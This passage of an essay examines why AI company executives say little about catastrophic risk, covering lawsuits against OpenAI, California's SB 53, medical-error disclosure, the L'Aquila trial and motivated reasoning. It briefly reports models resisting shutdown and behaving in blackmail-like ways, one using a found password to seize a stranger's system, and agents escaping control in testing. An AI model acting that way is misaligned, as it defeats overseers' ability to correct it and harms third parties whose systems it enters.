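Suits over harm that has already happened rely even more on companies' reassurances. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. As Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages.

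Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and named Altman as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with OpenAI's parental-controls page, and its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." The state later quotes Altman, but the quotation is about having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and complains that the advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Four of the ten counts are for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one is for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

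Altman's warnings about the end of the world might hurt him in court in Florida, where his 2015 remarks would count as his own admissions. A lawyer could argue that he feared the technology but advertised it to parents anyway. That argument would be much weaker without the advertisements.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has also prohibited frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

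The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Tranter's sincere estimate of 15% should fall within the exemption. If she believes the risk is 15% and her company announces that catastrophe is practically impossible, the exemption is unlikely to help. She can still decline to give a personal estimate, but the exemption removes the legal argument for reassuring people.

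SB 53 also bans misleading statements about whether a company follows its own safety framework. Here too a company has been accused of breaking a promise. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded the wording was "ambiguous".

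### Documents that silence doesn't hide

A lawyer who persuades Tranter to stop giving interviews prevents only the least incriminating evidence. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. Emails, test results and messages between colleagues are usually much more specific than anything an executive says on television, and so more useful to the widow.

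In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had to read parts of his unpublished diary to a jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. By 1 June Florida was quoting the diary in its own complaint, including the line "Making the money for us sounds great and all". Florida also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, and that the model got one week of evaluation when it needed months (Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*). Saying less in public would not have prevented that allegation, because it concerns decisions inside the company.

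Companies can resist subpoenas. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. But he also got the company to admit that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he put the number in the complaint.

Tranter might try leaving nothing on paper, but the widow's lawyer could still question her under oath about what she believed. Attorney–client privilege protects what she tells her lawyer, not the facts themselves. Judges sometimes excuse chief executives from such questioning if a lower-ranking employee knows as much. Otherwise, she would have to state her credence, refuse on some legal ground, or commit perjury. Deleting messages once she expects a lawsuit would be worse. Google failed to preserve employees' chats in a case brought by Epic Games, which it lost in 2023 after the judge told jurors they could assume the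 missing chats were bad for Google.

### Doctors who own up

Hospitals have argued with their lawyers for decades about whether to be candid after a patient is injured. Lawyers used to advise telling the patient nothing, because an admission would be used as evidence at trial.

The University of Michigan's hospitals dropped that policy in the early 2000s. Staff began to investigate injuries, tell patients what they had found, apologise for mistakes and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. If the hospital thought the care had been reasonable, it said so and defended the doctors. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) compared the years before and after in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*:

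| Monthly rate per 100,000 patient visits | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |

The hospitals also settled claims faster and spent less on lawyers and compensation. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, so the programme can't account for all of the improvement. In 2018 Kachalia and another team studied four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes, this time against comparison hospitals. Some did better on new claims and legal costs, and none did worse.

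The results for apologies are less encouraging. Most American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, on the theory that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) found that the laws brought faster settlements and smaller payments for serious injuries. But *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019), which used a national insurer's records for doctors in one specialty, found no substantial difference for those who regularly operated on patients. For those who didn't, the laws were followed by more lawsuits and larger payments.

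The study's explanation is that an apology can reveal a mistake the patient didn't know about. Someone who wakes up with the wrong knee operated on knows there has been a mistake, but someone whose doctor missed a diagnosis may not know until the doctor says sorry. The patient then knows about the mistake even if a law keeps the apology out of court. This is a plausible guess about the cause, since the study observed only the laws and not any apologies.

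If this is right, candour hurts executives most in court when it reveals something the victims couldn't have found out for themselves, which is also when people most need executives to speak. Tranter's general estimate adds little to what plaintiffs can already read in the newspapers, but her disclosure that a safeguard had failed would add a lot.

Michigan's doctors were also discussing injuries that had already happened to individual patients, and they offered money, which doesn't come with a warning about a future catastrophe. The hospital results refute the claim that admissions always increase liability, but they don't show that an AI company would face 65% fewer lawsuits if it published its p(doom).

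### The earthquake at L'Aquila

People often cite the L'Aquila trial in Italy as proof that experts who discuss risk in public may go to prison. By early 2009, months of small tremors had frightened the city, and a local technician was predicting a large earthquake. The government sent a panel of experts there on 31 March. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi thought a major earthquake unlikely in the short term but said nobody could rule it out.

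Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, said in a television interview that day that the scientific community saw no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. Many families in the area used to sleep outdoors after strong tremors. Survivors testified that relatives had stayed inside that night because the experts had said it was safe.

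In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutor had accused the seven of a superficial assessment that gave the public false comfort. Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, though the prosecutor had not accused the seven of failing to predict one. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015.

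So the only conviction that survived was that of De Bernardinis, the official who went on television to calm people down. Investigators had also tapped the phone of his boss, Guido Bertolaso, who the day before the meeting had described it as a "media operation" to reassure people. Italian criminal law differs greatly from American civil law, and the first verdict probably did teach some scientists to keep quiet. But Boschi's hedged statement that he couldn't rule out a large earthquake was much safer for him than the remark about wine was for De Bernardinis.

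### Whether the cost excuses silence

Candour does put a company at some legal disadvantage. The nonprofits' complaint would be weaker without the quotations, and Axios is right that a company's lawyers have reason to dislike them. Axios also gives the opposing argument that a company may look better to a court if it often talked about dangers and worked to reduce them, though that only helps if the work was real.

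Suppose, as a high estimate, that Tranter's frankness raises the chance of losing a $10 billion verdict by five percentage points. The expected cost is $500 million, a large sum even for her company. Divided among the eight billion people she thinks she is endangering, that is about six cents each, and few of them would accept so little in exchange for not knowing what she believes about the risk.

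If her company is liable, the money goes to people it has hurt, and evidence that it knew about the danger helps them get it. Keeping quiet to avoid creating that evidence saves the company money at its victims' expense. The landlord with the leaking boiler could likewise say that she didn't write to her tenants because, if they were poisoned, the letter would prove that she had known. That would be a very poor answer to Sissela Bok's question of whether she could defend her reason to them.

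Liability would be a better reason for silence if juries punished honest companies for harm they hadn't caused. Judges can exclude prejudicial evidence, but that protection is imperfect. A stronger complaint is that plaintiffs quote the companies that warn, so careful companies pay more than careless ones and may lose the race to them. The nonprofits' choice of defendants doesn't support this so far, but it could happen. American evidence law already deals with a similar problem. Under Rule 407, a plaintiff generally can't use a company's repairs after an accident to prove it was at fault, partly because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. Executives could ask Congress for similar protection for good-faith warnings about future systems. An executive who blames liability for her silence but has never asked for such a rule probably doesn't mind the silence much.

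A lawsuit may not be a loss for the public. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume without more safeguards.

Litigation does give Tranter a decent reason to be careful about what she says and when. She can stick to what she believes, say whether she means today's products or later ones, and avoid promising safeguards that her staff haven't built. While a case is under way, she can decline to discuss its facts. If prosecutors are investigating her personally, she has a right not to incriminate herself, and nobody should expect her to give it up in public. But legal advice not to discuss the July attack doesn't prevent her from saying what she thinks the next model might do.

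## Uneven candour about benefits and risks

Helen Tranter, the fictional chief executive, has real reasons to choose her words carefully. Nobody can check her estimate, and a plaintiff's lawyer may be listening. Either could explain why she says so little. She might also be afraid of losing customers and have adopted the other reasons because they sound better. Outsiders can't read her mind, so they have to compare her reason with the rest of what she says and does. Four questions help:

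1. Does she apply the reason to good news as well as bad?
2. Does it cover everything she keeps back, or only part of it?
3. Does she take the milder course it leaves open, such as giving a range when she can't defend a single figure?
4. Did she start giving the reason only when speaking became costly?

In the oil industry's case, company documents eventually became public. Scientists at Exxon began projecting global warming in the late 1970s. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared those projections with later temperatures and found that 63% to 83% of them were accurate. Yet in 1999 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on "completely unproven" models or "sheer speculation".

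Exxon did badly on all four questions. It kept forecasting oil demand decades ahead. It used real uncertainty about how fast the world would warm to cast doubt on whether there was a problem at all, when it could have published its own scientists' range of warming estimates. It also began expressing doubt publicly at the end of the 1980s, when governments started to discuss limiting emissions. This is an easy case because we now know the answer. It shows that the questions can expose a rationalization, but not how often they would wrongly implicate an innocent person.

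### How a convenient reason becomes a belief

Raymond may have believed what he said. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of how that happens in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She proposed that people who want to reach a certain conclusion recall and weigh evidence in whatever way is most likely to get them there, but still need "seemingly reasonable justifications". A rationalization is therefore often a fairly good argument that the speaker sincerely accepts. The usual sign of one is that the speaker withholds more than the argument justifies.

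Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) found that people held unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard. Students dipped a strip of paper in their own saliva to test for an enzyme. Those who thought the result meant a deficiency took longer to accept it than those who thought it meant good health, and they were more likely to test again. In an earlier study of opinions on the death penalty, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) found that telling people to be fair did little to reduce bias. Most of the bias disappeared when people were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same research the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Others can put a similar question to an executive by asking whether she applies her reason for silence about risks to good news too.

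The milder course matters because people often keep an excuse they could easily drop. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) gave people a choice of $5 each for themselves and a stranger, or $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the screen hid the stranger's payoff, but people could reveal it with one click at no charge. Nearly half didn't click. Among people in this version whose payoffs were the same as in the first, fewer than four in ten split the money equally. An executive who says she has no exact figure, and doesn't offer a rough one, is also keeping an excuse she could easily drop.

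Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had students play the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident and guess what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The two sides' guesses differed by about $18,500 when students knew their side before reading the file, but by only about $6,900 when they read the file first. So an opinion that someone formed before having a stake in it deserves more trust.

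An important weakness of these findings is that they may not reflect wishful thinking. A healthy student has good reason to be surprised by a bad result, whatever he hopes, and a surprising result deserves a second look. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) made this point about research on political opinions, where people with different prior beliefs can disagree about the same evidence without any wishful thinking. Such questions remain unsettled, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) discusses three of them.

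Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* quotes Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies motivated reasoning, as saying that even scientists sometimes bend their judgment of evidence towards the results they want. Kahan adds, half joking, that motivated reasoners may notice the fault only in people who disagree with them. Readers who already dislike Sam Altman may have the same bias when reading what follows.

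### The same people on good news

| Speaker | On benefits and growth | On catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence may come "in a few thousand days" (September 2024); revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030 (November 2025) | "Very low", with no number or range (July 2026) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An end to disease, "maybe within the next decade or so" (April 2025) | No number, but "definitely non-zero" (July 2025) |
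| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence is "now in sight" (July 2025) | It will raise "novel safety concerns" (same letter) |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | $3–4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure by 2030 (August 2025) | Hinton's 10% is "not grounded on science" (September 2026) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 (October 2024) | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (2025) |

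Only Amodei gives figures for both benefits and risks. Altman's statements about the two are the most lopsided. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, so he was dating an unprecedented event to the early 2030s without past cases or a tested theory to go on. That is hard to reconcile with the excuse he gave TMZ in July for not putting a number on extinction, that he wasn't good enough at predicting the future.

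Altman has acknowledged getting an optimistic forecast wrong. According to the Chinese transcript in 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), he told the podcaster David Senra on 23 August that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry soon after its release in 2023. He said he had misjudged the speed of the change, because people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same way. Admitting this seems to have done him very little harm. He could treat an estimate of catastrophic risk the same way, by giving it publicly and correcting it if it proved wrong.

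His forecast of superintelligence also commits him to more than he admits, because it supplies half of the estimate he won't give:

chance of catastrophe from superintelligence by 2035 = chance that someone builds it by 2035 × chance of catastrophe if they do

Suppose an executive thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds a superintelligence by 2035, and that the overall risk of catastrophe is "very low", meaning under 1%. They must also think the chance of catastrophe once a superintelligence exists is under about 1.7%. The executive is therefore claiming a better than 98% chance that the industry controls its first superintelligence, while Anthropic's head of alignment science says his company has no plan for doing so. This claim needs a defence, but it is hard to notice when the executive says only that the risk is "very low".

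Hassabis was more even-handed. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a number would imply a precision that isn't there, but added that the risk was probably not negligible. This rules out odds like one in a billion, so he did give the kind of rough estimate that his reason allowed. His forecast of the benefits, "maybe within the next decade or so", is about as loose, though he gave a timeframe only for the benefits.

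A company can find a wide range useful when it concerns money. Court documents unsealed in April 2025 showed that Meta had forecast revenue from generative AI of between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in 2035. Meta seems to have found the forecast informative even though the top of the range was three times the bottom and the year was more than a decade away.

### Innocent reasons for being uneven

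Executives have better evidence about some good news than about extinction. When Altman promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" in an interview for Allen (2026), *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he was talking about systems his own staff had built. When Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's annual rate of revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, he was reporting a measured figure. An executive can therefore be confident about next month's model without knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe. This doesn't excuse confidence about cures or superintelligence ten years away, because those forecasts depend on the same unbuilt technology as the catastrophe does.

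Interviewers also want a percentage for the risk of catastrophe but accept "maybe" for the end of disease. Nobody presses Hassabis for the probability that AI will cure all disease, and he might refuse to give that number too. The fair comparison is therefore between equally loose statements, and an executive who says "maybe ten years" about a cure ought to be willing to speak as loosely about the danger.

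Amodei was once uneven in the other direction. In "Machines of Loving Grace", the 2024 essay in which he made his forecast about biology, he explained why Anthropic had talked more about risks than benefits. One reason was that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they list AI's benefits. That reason also suited Anthropic's reputation for caution, so anyone who judges Altman by what he leaves unsaid should judge Amodei the same way. Amodei then published some 14,000 words on the benefits, which suggests that the reason didn't constrain him much.

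### Altman from 2015 to 2026

Comparing dates can show whether an executive gave a reason only once speaking openly began to harm their interests. Altman is the best case to examine because he was talking about extinction before OpenAI existed. The table's entries for 2023 and May 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's record.

| Date | What Altman said | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
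| 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Not yet founded |
| May 2023 | Asks the Senate for federal licensing and outside audits; signs the statement on extinction | Worth nearly $30 billion |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Discussing a share sale at $86 billion |
| May 2025 | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI | Worth $300 billion |
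| July 2026 | The odds are "very low", with no number | Preparing to sell shares to the public |
| September 2026 | No gamble with humanity is OK, and development should be slower | Puts the sale off until 2027 |

Until July 2026, the entries in the table make it look as if he worried less as he had more to lose. His objection to estimates was also new, because his 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world was itself a very loose estimate. The remark may have been a joke, since he added that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* calls it ill-advised if it was one. But he made the point about humanity's greatest threat in a blog post that same year, and nothing in the post reads like a joke.

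Altman can reply that he changed his mind. He told Allen this September that AI "has gone better than people thought it was going to go", and this has some basis. In 2015 many people who worried about superintelligence imagined a machine that would follow instructions so literally that it caused disaster, whereas today's models usually understand what their users want. That is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but not by much, because the evidence comes from systems that people can still correct. In the same interview he said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", which is hard to reconcile with odds so low that they need no further description.

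His change of mind about licensing is harder to explain innocently. He asked senators for it in 2023, when it was a distant prospect, and opposed government approval two years later, when OpenAI was worth ten times as much. He might have concluded that the government would handle licensing badly, or that China would gain from the delay. If so, he owes the public an explanation of why those concerns now outweigh a danger he had called existential.

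The last row is hard to explain by money alone. With a share sale approaching, Altman had more reason than ever to be reassuring, but he told Shontell that he would defy his investors if he had to stop. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must set the pace. A cynic would point out that reassurance had become risky too, since the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's post had already alarmed people and Amodei was about to call for a slowdown. Altman's record fits both a man who says what is convenient and one who was frightened by what his models had begun to do, and the dates alone can't distinguish between them.

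Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016 but wrote of "novel safety concerns" in 2025, so he acknowledged more risk as Meta invested more in AI. Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014 and was still giving warnings in 2024, a year after he founded xAI. However, the Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that xAI itself shared nothing publicly about extreme risks.

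### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many critics instead suspect the executives who do talk about catastrophe of having a commercial motive. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, calls the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, written in June 2026 after Anthropic had published a report on AI that improves itself, he asks readers to imagine a glossy report from Ford. It says that the company's pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

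The fact that a company keeps building AI doesn't prove that its warnings are fake. Newport argues that companies should stop immediately and try to stop everyone else if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. But an executive could sincerely believe that somebody will build the technology anyway and that a careful company at the front makes disaster less likely, even if that belief is self-serving or wrong.

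Newport wants the AI companies to behave like ordinary sellers of consumer products, explain the benefits, and affirm that they don't intend any existential damage. This remedy is odd, because an executive who privately believes there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be building the same dangerous system and telling people less about it. If Ford's engineers expected its trucks to catch fire, the scandal would be that Ford was selling them. A reader of Newport's blog made a similar point by comparing the AI companies with the oil companies of the 1970s, which knew of a grave risk and hid it.

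Alexander distinguishes three versions of the accusation that companies exaggerate the danger: that they do it to make the product sound powerful, to distract from the harm it already does, or to persuade governments to ban smaller rivals. He answers all three partly by asking when the leaders began giving these warnings. A warning made before the money arrived looks sincere, for the same reason that silence beginning with the money looks suspicious. Amodei was discussing extinction in 2013. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that competing organisations might let safety slide, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. He proposed something similar in September 2026.

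Alexander also cites people who lost money by warning about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which may have cost him $2 million. Grace (2026), in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, recalls running an online reading group on superintelligence in 2014, when most people around her thought the danger was at least ten years off. OpenAI was founded the following year and Anthropic in 2021.

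Another problem for the marketing theory is that the richest technology companies haven't promoted their products with talk of extinction, as we would expect them to if it sold software. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped.

The leaders may still exaggerate. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the story of a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false", but allowed that chief executives might sometimes overstate things to hype a product, according to openparliament.ca. A sincere belief can also be useful to a company. Semafor reports that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House strengthened its safety-first reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that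 the companies invented the danger, but it doesn't settle whether business interests influence when and how strongly they talk about it, as Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence suspected.

### What candour costs

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, quoted by Stanciuc, that "statements by our executives have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism" from influential politicians. The company listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement of the rules, worse treatment in government contracts, and visa problems for its staff. President Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic nevertheless told investors that it expected to keep speaking about policy.

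It is unclear how much of this trouble came from talking about catastrophe. The biggest dispute began in February, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. A company that refused the same military uses but never mentioned extinction would probably have been treated much the same way.

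An executive could reasonably fear that a president who dislikes warnings will punish whoever gives them, and might add that if the government ruins the careful companies, the careless ones will be left. The argument has some merit, but Anthropic's survival weakens it. Its share sale succeeded anyway, as Direct Message News notes, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand before the sale. A start-up with six months' cash and one large government customer would be much more vulnerable and would have a better case for being careful about its tone, but neither company would be justified in saying that the danger was small.

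The reasons for holding back don't account well for what Anthropic's prospectus leaves out. If the company had kept quiet to avoid helping attackers, it would have withheld the details and stated its overall judgment. It came closer to giving the details and withholding the judgment. Mills reports that the filing describes models behaving in ways that resembled blackmail, including attempts to resist a shutdown, and an incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain control of a stranger's system. Legal caution may explain why the filing gives no probability of catastrophe, but not why Anthropic hasn't published an official estimate anywhere else. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) suggests that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, addressed to the public, and no rule stops a company from writing one now.

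The founders' letter in the same filing is more even-handed, in that it is vague about both benefits and risks. Ortutay quotes its remark that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good".

### What a bad motive proves

Forecasting benefits more freely than risks is evidence about an executive's motive, and a rough calculation with invented figures shows how strong it might be. Suppose that 90% of executives who keep quiet for commercial reasons have this uneven record, and that 40% of the sincere ones do too, for innocent reasons like those above. Someone who began by thinking the two motives equally likely should, on seeing an uneven record, raise the probability of a commercial motive to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. That is grounds for suspicion but well short of proof. An even record would be stronger evidence, because it would lower the probability to 0.1 ÷ (0.1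 + 0.6), or about 14%.

Failures on the four questions tend to come together, so failing all four is not four times as suspicious as failing one. Someone who is reluctant to discuss a subject will probably avoid ranges as well as figures, whatever the reason. The questions are more informative when the answers differ, as they do for Hassabis, who gave a date only for the benefits but was willing to call the risk more than negligible.

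An executive's motive for giving a reason is also not evidence of whether the reason is correct. Altman is right that nobody can calculate the odds of extinction, even if he said so to calm investors. People use that point to argue for silence about the risk, and their argument would fail at the same step if he owned no shares in anything.

Motive matters much more for claims that only the speaker can check. If Tranter says on television that she thinks the risk is very low, viewers have only her word that she does. They have good grounds for doubting it if she has also predicted a cure for cancer by 2034, refused to give even a range for the probability of disaster, and started citing the limits of forecasting in the year her company became valuable.
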